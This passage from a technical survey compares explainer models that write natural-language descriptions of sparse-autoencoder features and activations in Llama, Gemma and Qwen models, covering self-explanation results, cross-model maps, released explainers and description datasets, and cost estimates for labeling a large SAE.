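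The results for a second subject, Gemma-2-9B, are more direct evidence against the strict hypothesis. The chat version of Gemma-2-9B described the base model's features much better than the base model itself did, with a judge score of 57.1 against 43.5. Llama-3.1-8B scored 34.5, barely above the 33.1 from a lookup in the same layer. Li and colleagues think that the abilities Gemma gained from instruction tuning outweighed the small loss in similarity. On Llama, instruction tuning made no difference to the judge score and slightly lowered the simulation scores, so the effect may be specific to Gemma. The chat version is still worth trying when training an explainer for a base model, since using it takes no extra resources.

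Pepper and colleagues argue that freezing the explainer preserves whatever privileged access exists, but their frozen model had no clear advantage over LoRA fine-tuning in the comparison described earlier.

### Predicting what a model will do

Li and colleagues also found that self-explanation works better on two tasks that don't involve feature descriptions. In activation patching, an experimenter runs the subject on a sentence such as "Paris is the capital of" and replaces some of its activations with those from "Rome is the capital of". The explainer predicts whether the answer changes, and to what. In input ablation, the subject answers a multiple-choice question that comes with a hint, and the explainer predicts what would happen without the hint. The table shows how often the whole prediction was correct.

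| Subject | Explainer | Activation patching | Input ablation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-8B | 64.0% | 83.4% |
| Qwen3-8B | Llama-3.1-8B | 54.1% | 58.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Llama-3.1-8B | 48.6% | 63.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-8B | 41.7% | 56.7% |

Qwen3-8B and Llama each predict their own results better than the other model does, so the advantage can't come from one of them simply being a better explainer. It also has little to do with reading vectors. When Li and colleagues removed the activation from the patching prompt, Qwen3-8B still predicted its own results 59.9% of the time, more often than Llama did with the activation. Llama's score on itself fell only to 45.2%, still above Qwen's score on Llama with the activation. A copy of the subject tends to give the same answers as the subject, which helps with both tasks even if the copy can't interpret vectors.

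Evidence is mixed on whether models explain their own ordinary behaviour better than other models do. In *Would this change your answer?* (2026), Karvonen, Ong and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to judge claims about how a model's response would change if the prompt were different. They trained each model once on claims about itself and once on claims about the other. Models trained on the other's behaviour did as well as those trained on their own, so the study found no evidence of privileged access. In contrast, *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) found that models' explanations of their own decisions helped a separate model predict the explainer's behaviour more than explanations from other model families did, even when the other models were stronger.

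The tie with Llama-3-8B is the most relevant evidence for feature descriptions. It suggests that an explainer needs vectors similar to the subject model's, or a good mapping to them, but doesn't need to be the same model.

### Larger models that explain themselves

Larger models are better at explaining their own features. In tests by Meng and colleagues, SAEVerbalizer's best agreement with 12,000 training pairs was 19.6% for the 1B model, 32.9% for the 4B and 48.1% for the 27B. Each model reached its best agreement at a layer about a quarter of the way through.

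This comparison changes several things at once, as Meng and colleagues acknowledge. The subject and the explainer grow together, and each model has its own SAE. The larger model also has more layers left to process the vector after injection, since Gemma 3 27B has 62 layers and the 1B version 26. Each result comes from a single training run. More data didn't help the smallest model, whose agreement was 17.6% with 24,000 pairs.

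Pepper and colleagues tried to separate self-interpretation from general ability. They used four sizes of the Qwen-2.5 chat models, from 7 to 72 billion parameters, and the Wikipedia topic vectors described earlier. For each model, they trained a full-matrix adapter on vectors from the middle half of its layers, then used each resulting description as a query to search for the right topic. As a control, they asked the same model to describe the topic without naming it, and ran the same search with that description. The control measures how much the model knows about the topics and how well it can express that knowledge.

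The control always did better than the adapter, but it leveled off at an intermediate size while the adapter kept improving up to 72B, so the gap between them shrank. Without training, injection found the right topic among the top 100 results less than 2% of the time at every size.

This is better evidence than SAEVerbalizer's, because all four models describe the same 50,000 or so topics. Still, a shrinking gap doesn't prove that self-interpretation improves faster than general ability. The control may have leveled off because the search task had become too easy. A full matrix also has more weights for larger models, with 12.8 million for the 7B model and 67 million for the 72B model. The larger models had more training vectors per topic too, because the middle half contains 14 layers in the 7B model and 32 in the 32B model.

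Averaged over the middle layers, scores rose with every step in model size. But when each model was scored at its single best layer, the 32B model put the right topic first 32.3% of the time, compared with 39.9% for the 14B model. Pepper and colleagues point out that these two models have vectors of the same length, so their adapters have the same capacity. The 32B model's best layer was also much earlier, at 38% of its depth, while the other three models' best layers were between 63% and 73%.

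These experiments used topic vectors, which are easier to describe than SAE features. Pepper and colleagues' adapters also did better on SAE features from Llama-3.3-70B than on those from Llama-3.1-8B, but the SAE, its labels and the model that wrote the test texts differed too, so the subject model's size is only one possible cause.

### Carrying features into a larger explainer

If a large explainer is better, it would be useful to give it the features of a small subject. Meng and colleagues did this with a linear map from the small model's vectors to those of Gemma 3 27B. They ran the same unlabeled text through both models and fitted

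$$A(x) = Wx + b$$

so that the small model's vector $x$ for each token came as close as possible to the large model's vector for the same token. Neither model changed during this training. To convert a decoder direction $v$, they used the change that it causes in the output of the map:

$$A(h + v) - A(h) = Wv.$$

The offset $b$ cancels because a direction is a difference between two activations. The 27B explainer then receives $Wv$ as if it were one of its own features.

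The table compares this with the small models' own explainers, which Meng and colleagues trained on 24,000 pairs each. It gives the percentage of test features on which the explainer agreed with the reference.

| Features from | Explainer | Typical filtered features | Clearest features | Clearest, low index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B, layer 7 | 1B model's own | 17.6 | 14.7 | 35.5 |
| Gemma 3 1B, layer 7 | 27B, through the map | 18.2 | 17.4 | 39.0 |
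| Gemma 3 4B, layer 9 | 4B model's own | 37.6 | 39.4 | 56.0 |
| Gemma 3 4B, layer 9 | 27B, through the map | 32.8 | 32.1 | 49.0 |

The gains for the 1B model are small. On typical features the gain is only 0.6 points, and there is no gain over the 1B explainer trained on 12,000 pairs, which reached 19.6%. For the 4B model, the map lowered agreement by 5 to 7 points, a drop too large to be noise on the two larger test sets.

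The 27B explainer agreed with the references on 52.3% of typical features from its own SAE but only 18.2% of those from the 1B model, hardly more than a 1B explainer did. The 1B model's low score must therefore come from something other than the size of its explainer. Its features may be harder to name, its reference descriptions may be worse, or the map may lose information that the 27B model needs. The experiment can't separate these causes, but fine-tuning the 27B model on a few thousand of the 1B model's features, through the map, would help.

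The map needs no descriptions of the new subject's features and no further training of the explainer, so 33% agreement could be a good start for a subject with no labeled SAE. It does require text that lines up token by token in both models. This was simple here because the Gemma models share a tokenizer, but models from different families usually split text differently. Meng and colleagues did not test the map outside the Gemma family.

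Li and colleagues' fitted projection for the 70B model works on the same principle, but they then trained it and the explainer on descriptions of the subject's features. That extra training may be why their larger explainer came close to the subject's own scores.

### One explainer for many subject models

*Universal Activation Verbalizer* uses a single model, Qwen3-4B, to read activations from several model families. An adapter converts each activation into artificial tokens, and a LoRA correction adjusts Qwen3-4B to read them. Each of the four subjects, which were Llama, Gemma and Yi models with 4 to 34 billion parameters, had its own adapter. The system's answers to questions about a text had BERTScores from 0.354 to 0.377 across the subjects. The largest subject, Yi-1.5-34B, had the highest score, but Llama-3.1-8B scored higher than Gemma-3-12B, so size alone did not determine the score.

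The shared 4B reader scored 0.369 on Llama-3.1-8B's activations, while Llama scored 0.379 on its own. Across the subjects the developers compared, models generally read their own activations slightly better, but the developers describe the two arrangements as largely comparable.

They also tested whether the LoRA correction could stay fixed when the subject model changes, so that a new subject would need only a new adapter. Reusing the correction trained on Qwen3-4B's activations lowered the score on Llama's activations to 0.346. Reusing the correction trained on Llama's activations for Qwen3-4B caused no loss, with a score of 0.347 compared with 0.344 for full training.

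Larger readers generally scored higher on Llama's activations, though the 4B and 8B readers were about equal. Qwen3 readers with 0.6, 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters scored 0.323, 0.369, 0.368 and 0.388. The 4B reader also took less compute to train, at about 14 GPU-hours per epoch, compared with about 34 for a 12-billion-parameter model reading its own activations. This was partly because the activations were saved beforehand, so the subject model did not have to stay in memory.

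The savings are smaller for someone who wants to cover a whole model, because each subject and each layer needs its own adapter and the full training set has roughly 1.4 million examples. All of these tests used whole activations from texts of at most 64 tokens. A decoder direction is a different kind of input, so the results make a shared feature describer plausible but don't show that it would work.

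### Fine-tuned copies of the subject

People often fine-tune a released model, and training a new explainer for every copy would take a lot of compute. Blasi Núñez and colleagues tested whether the natural language autoencoders that Anthropic released for four open models still work on fine-tuned versions. For each model, they used 20 copies that other researchers had trained to hint at a secret word without saying it. They measured the autoencoder's reconstruction score, the FVE, on neutral prompts and on prompts about the secret word.

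They also measured how far fine-tuning had moved the activations, using the squared distance between the fine-tuned and original activations for the same token, divided by the variance of the original model's activations on neutral prompts. A value of 1 means fine-tuning moved an activation about as far as activations on neutral prompts typically differ from one another.

| Subject model | Median shift, secret-word prompts | Change in FVE, secret-word prompts | Change in FVE, neutral prompts |
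|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.300 | +0.101 | +0.091 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.263 | −0.019 | +0.045 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.516 | −0.045 | +0.048 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.720 | −0.309 | −0.075 |

The autoencoders lost little reconstruction accuracy on three of the four models. Llama-3.3-70B's lost much of its accuracy on secret-word prompts, but it started out so accurate that it was still comparable to Qwen's on the original model. Llama's activations shifted the most, but this only partly explains the loss, because Gemma-3-27B's also shifted a lot with little loss. For the same amount of shift, Llama's autoencoder lost at least 2.8 times as much FVE as any of the others.

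Heavy further training made the original Qwen autoencoder unusable on Qwen2.5-Coder, which comes from the same base model but was trained on more than 5.5 trillion additional tokens, mostly code. A copy of Qwen trained briefly to sound more human showed no significant change.

Good reconstruction doesn't guarantee true descriptions, as the earlier tests of these autoencoders showed. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) checked the descriptions more directly by applying unchanged verbalizers to twelve secret-word models, three for each of the four original models. The descriptions named the secret word at 14% to 27% of token positions. The same text produced a different word depending on which model processed it, so the verbalizer must have used information in the activations beyond the text itself.

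Fine-tuning the subject model doesn't change the SAE's decoder directions, so a feature explainer that takes only the direction as input produces the same description for every fine-tuned copy. Pepper and colleagues relied on this when they applied SAEs trained on the base version of Llama-3.1-8B to the chat version, and their adapters still produced useful descriptions. But fine-tuning can change which texts activate a feature, and the only way to find out whether the old description still fits is to score it on the new model's activations.

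### Explainers that read examples

Explainers that read example texts don't need a map between models, so they can come from any model family, as when GPT-4 described GPT-2's neurons. A team can also switch to a stronger explainer when one comes out.

A trained text reader might not transfer as easily. Transluce's 8-billion-parameter explainer learned from the neurons of one model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, with brackets around that model's tokens. Another subject model may split words differently, and its units may respond to other patterns. MILAN scored lower on BigGAN after training only on other networks, which shows that the loss from transfer can be large.

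This flexibility requires a search for exemplars. Fitting a linear map also requires running both models on text, but the map then works for every SAE on that layer. For a single SAE on a new subject, collecting exemplars and prompting a general model is therefore probably simpler. A map, or an explainer built from the subject itself, makes more sense for a team that expects to train many SAEs on the same model.

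## Released explainers and description datasets, and how to choose among them

Most public explainers and descriptions cover a few families of open models, mainly Llama 3, Gemma and Qwen. Anyone working on one of these can often download an explainer, or descriptions to train one on. The tables below are current as of December 2026. "Unconfirmed" means that no public copy or statement is known, although one may exist.

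### Explainers

Transluce has released the most complete set. Its Hugging Face page lists 14 models, six of which are explainers or simulators. The 2024 pair is *llama_8b_explainer*, which writes descriptions from example texts, and *llama_8b_simulator*, which scores those descriptions. The explainer's documentation page is empty, so users have to get the prompt format from the write-up by Choi and colleagues and its accompanying code (Transluce, 2024).

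The other four models come from Li and colleagues. Three are explainers that read a vector from the residual stream of Llama-3.1-8B. They started from Llama-3.1-8B itself, its predecessor Llama-3-8B, and its chat version. The first two are the better default because the explainer built from the chat version had slightly lower simulation scores. The fourth model is a simulator for SAE features. The page does not include the team's explainers built on Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-70B.

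The MIT license on Transluce's models allows almost any use, but the models are modified versions of Meta's Llama, which has its own license. Anyone who plans to redistribute them should read both licenses.

The code for SAEExplainer (He and colleagues) is public, but the weights do not seem to be. Training a replacement takes a GPU with 40 GB of memory if the subject model has 8 or 9 billion parameters, or 80 GB if it has 27 billion. The adapters by Pepper and colleagues are quicker to recreate.

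| Release | Describes | Reads | Size (parameters) | License | What is public |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explainer by Choi and colleagues, October 2024 | Neurons of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Example texts | 8B | MIT | Weights, code, training descriptions |
| Simulator by Choi and colleagues, October 2024 | Scores descriptions of those neurons | A description and a text | 8B | MIT | Weights, code |
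| Three explainers by Li and colleagues, weights updated January 2026 | Residual-stream directions of Llama-3.1-8B | A vector and its layer number | 8B each | MIT (confirmed for the Llama-3-8B version) | Weights, code, training descriptions |
| Simulator by Li and colleagues, December 2025 | Scores descriptions of SAE features | A description and a text | 8B | MIT | Weights, code |
| Adapters by Pepper and colleagues, February 2026 | SAE features and topic vectors of Llama, Gemma and Qwen models | A vector | 4,097 to 16.8 million for an 8B model | Unconfirmed | Topic dataset; weights and code unconfirmed |
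| SAEExplainer by He and colleagues, June 2026 | SAE features of Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 | A vector | 8B, 9B, 27B | Unconfirmed | Code; weights unconfirmed |
| SAEVerbalizer, 2026 | SAE features of Gemma 3 | A vector | 1B, 4B, 27B | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed |
| Anthropic's natural language autoencoders, May 2026 | Single activations of four open models | An activation | 7B to 70B | Unconfirmed | Weights, training library |

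Anthropic trained its natural language autoencoders on activations from real text, but Lin and Chanin (2026), in the Neuronpedia blog post *Natural Language Autoencoders*, passed SAE feature vectors to the verbalizer for Gemma-3-27B without any changes. Some of the descriptions were passable and fit the features' top exemplars. Lin and Chanin call the trial "super unscientific" and cannot explain why it sometimes works.

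They also used the autoencoders to score existing labels. One method uses the reconstructor to turn a label into a vector, then compares that vector with the feature's direction. The scores were almost always very bad, probably because the reconstructor learned to rebuild whole activations and one feature is a small part of an activation. Comparing the label with the verbalizer's text worked somewhat better, especially when they used only the last paragraph, which tends to be about the token itself.

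Neuronpedia's hosted version limits each user to 120 requests an hour. At one feature per request, describing all the features in an SAE with 131,072 features would take about 45 days. Users with larger jobs can run the verbalizers themselves, and Neuronpedia has published reduced-precision copies for Gemma-3-27B and Llama-3.3-70B.

### Descriptions

Neuronpedia has the largest collection of descriptions. It offers search over 50 million features and other vectors and holds more than five terabytes of activations, descriptions and metadata. Lin and Chanin ask users to download this data in bulk from the site's exports instead of requesting features one at a time.

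| Set | Units covered | Descriptions | Model that wrote them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron database by Choi and colleagues | All 458,752 neurons of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, positive and negative ends | 917,504 | Fine-tuned GPT-4o mini, best of 25 |
| Llama Scope, on Neuronpedia | SAEs for all 32 layers of Llama-3.1-8B, in two sizes | Up to 5.2 million | GPT-4o mini by default |
| Goodfire, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | SAE for layer 19 | 45,418 | Unconfirmed |
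| Goodfire, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | SAE for layer 50 | 61,521 | Unconfirmed |
| Gemma Scope 2, on Neuronpedia | SAEs and transcoders for Gemma 3 | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed |
| Qwen Scope, on Neuronpedia | SAEs for one middle layer each of Qwen 3.5 2B, 9B and 27B | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed |
| EleutherAI | SAE features of GPT-2 and other models | Partly public through a dashboard; full set unconfirmed | Mainly Llama 3 and 3.1 70B |
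| Topics by Pepper and colleagues | 49,637 Wikipedia topics | About 840,000 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |

The Llama Scope figure is the number of residual-stream features in the two sizes. Features that never fired on Neuronpedia's sample may have no description. Lin and Chanin show a label that Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote for a Gemma-3-27B feature, but one label doesn't establish which model wrote the other labels in any set.

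Paulo and colleagues also released the software behind their descriptions, now called Delphi. It generates and scores descriptions for any SAE, so for a new SAE it is more useful than the released descriptions.

Descriptions without exemplars are hard to filter or test. Pepper and colleagues could not compute detection scores for Goodfire's 8B SAE because no activating texts for it were public. Goodfire put the weights of both SAEs on Hugging Face, but according to a February 2026 note on its *Understanding and Steering Llama 3 with Sparse Autoencoders*, the company has deprecated its SAE demo interface and API. Anyone who wants to use these features long term should keep local copies of the SAE and the labels.

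The topic dataset works with any subject model, because each topic comes with a prompt such as "Tell me about factorials." A user can run the prompts through a new model to get vectors to pair with the descriptions. Claude wrote the descriptions in four passes, which sometimes contradicted each other. For example, some descriptions of "Left Ginza", part of the scripture of the Mandaean religion, were about a district of Tokyo. Claude then rated how consistent each topic's descriptions were, and Pepper and colleagues dropped the 0.7% of topics that scored below 9 out of 10. The API calls cost about $300 in total. However, earlier results showed that an adapter trained only on topics can do worse on SAE features than no training.

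### Practical limits

Explainers that take vectors as input need custom code, because ordinary text-generation software accepts only tokens. Transluce provides code that inserts the vector in place of a token's embedding. The other systems insert it at different positions, layers and strengths, and a mistake in any of these settings usually produces a fluent but wrong description instead of an error message. Users can check their set-up before describing new features by running the explainer on a few dozen features that have known exemplars and come from the SAE it was trained on. If those descriptions are poor, the set-up is probably wrong.

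The rest of the prompt also has to match. Pepper and colleagues use no system message, and the model's answer starts after an opening quotation mark and ends at the closing one. They warn that models other than Llama may expect a system message.

Simulators have a different restriction: they predict one activation per token, so they need to split text the same way as the subject model. Transluce's simulators split text the way Llama does. The newer one loads the Llama-3.1-8B tokenizer and also needs Transluce's own software. If a subject model from another family treats "Submissions" as one token with an activation of 8, but the simulator splits it into "Sub" and "missions" and predicts 7 and 2, the predictions no longer match the activations one to one. Taking the larger prediction for each word would be a reasonable fix, but no one seems to have tested it. Detection scoring avoids the problem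 because the judge reads whole excerpts.

The training data is also less varied than the number of releases suggests, because the 2024 explainer, both simulators, the explainers by Li and colleagues and SAEExplainer's warm-up on Llama all relied on descriptions by GPT-4o mini. If one of these explainers scores highly with one of these simulators, part of the score may reflect shared phrasing, so a judge from another model family is a better check.

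Labels on Neuronpedia can also change. A feature's page gives the recipe and model behind each label and has a button for generating a new label, recently with Claude Haiku 4.5. Anyone who trains on these labels should record the download date and keep only labels made with one recipe and one model.

### A worked choice: 131,072 features on an 8B model

Suppose a team has trained an SAE with 131,072 features on the residual stream of an open 8B model and wants a description of every feature. The table lists the three options.

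| | Prompted frontier model | Transluce's 2024 explainer | Explainer that reads vectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data needed first | About 10 million tokens of text like the SAE's training data | The same text | None for Llama-3.1-8B; for other models, several thousand good descriptions of features from the same layer |
| What to run | The subject model and SAE over the text, then one prompt per feature | The same pass, then up to 25 attempts per feature and a scorer | Training if no explainer exists, then one short answer per feature |
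| What to spot-check | Labels that are too broad; weak activations | Scores on fresh excerpts; labels that describe the brackets; garbled characters | Confident labels for features with no clear pattern; repeated stock phrases |

**The prompted model.** Running the SAE over the text produces fairly little data. Goodfire's 8B SAE has 91 active features per token, so 10 million tokens give 910 million activations, or about 11 gigabytes at 12 bytes each. EleutherAI's prompts averaged 963 tokens. At that length and July 2024 prices, describing every feature once would cost about $450 in total with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and $20 with GPT-4o mini.

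Some features can be described without a language model. EleutherAI looked for features with at most 20 different tokens in the top 80% of their activations, then placed each of those tokens after 19 random ones. If the feature still fires, the context doesn't matter and a list of the tokens is a good description. In GPT-2, a substantial share of early-layer features passed this kind of test.

Rare features are the main gap. If the new SAE resembles the Gemma SAE of the same size that Paulo and colleagues tested, about 20,000 of its features would never fire in the sample, so the model would have no examples to describe them from.

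The explainer that reads examples needs the same pass over the text, and it reaches its published quality only with repeated sampling. Based on Transluce's figures, scoring 25 candidate descriptions for every feature would take about 410 GPU-hours, and generating them on the team's own GPUs would take roughly as long again. The simulator works only with models that use Llama's tokenizer. This option makes sense for a team that has spare GPUs and can't send data to an outside company, but such a team could also prompt a larger open model. Descriptions already exist for the neurons of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

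If the subject is Llama-3.1-8B, the team can immediately use one of the released explainers that read vectors. Pepper and colleagues measured an 8B model generating 1,521 tokens per second on one A100. At that speed and 26 tokens per description (the average in Transluce's database), describing the whole SAE would take less than 40 minutes. The explainer also describes features that never fire in the sample, but the team could check those descriptions only with generated texts.

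For another 8B model, the team has to train an explainer. Qwen3-8B is convenient because Neuronpedia already has labels and exemplars for an SAE at layer 18. If the new SAE is at the same layer, the team can filter those labels, train on them, and apply the explainer to the new features. For Llama-3.1-8B, Pepper and colleagues trained their adapters with a learning rate of 0.01 and a starting scale of 5. They used a starting scale of 30 for the 70B version, so a new model needs a short search for this setting.

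Without existing labels, the team would first have to prompt a model to describe several thousand features. Describing 8,000 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet would cost about $27 at 2024 prices, and describing the other 123,000 the same way would add about $420. For one SAE, saving $420 doesn't justify building and testing a new explainer. For 32 SAEs of this size, one per layer, the prompted descriptions would cost about $14,000, and a single trained explainer could describe the features in all of them.

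Before labeling everything, the team should run its candidate methods on the same 300 random features. For detection, EleutherAI's sampling is a good starting point. It uses five excerpts from each tenth of the activation range and 20 random excerpts that don't activate the feature. The team should add a few harder non-activating excerpts that contain the described word. Based on the 2024 cost estimate by Paulo and colleagues, scoring all three methods this way would cost about $50. The team can also count identical labels across the SAE for free, which would have revealed the Goodfire label that 51 features share.

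The choice depends mostly on the subject model. For a residual-stream SAE on Llama-3.1-8B, the released vector explainer is the best first pass, and the team can prompt a frontier model to describe the features the team plans to study or steer. For a single SAE on any other 8B model, or one trained on attention or feed-forward outputs, prompting a frontier model is simpler and safer.
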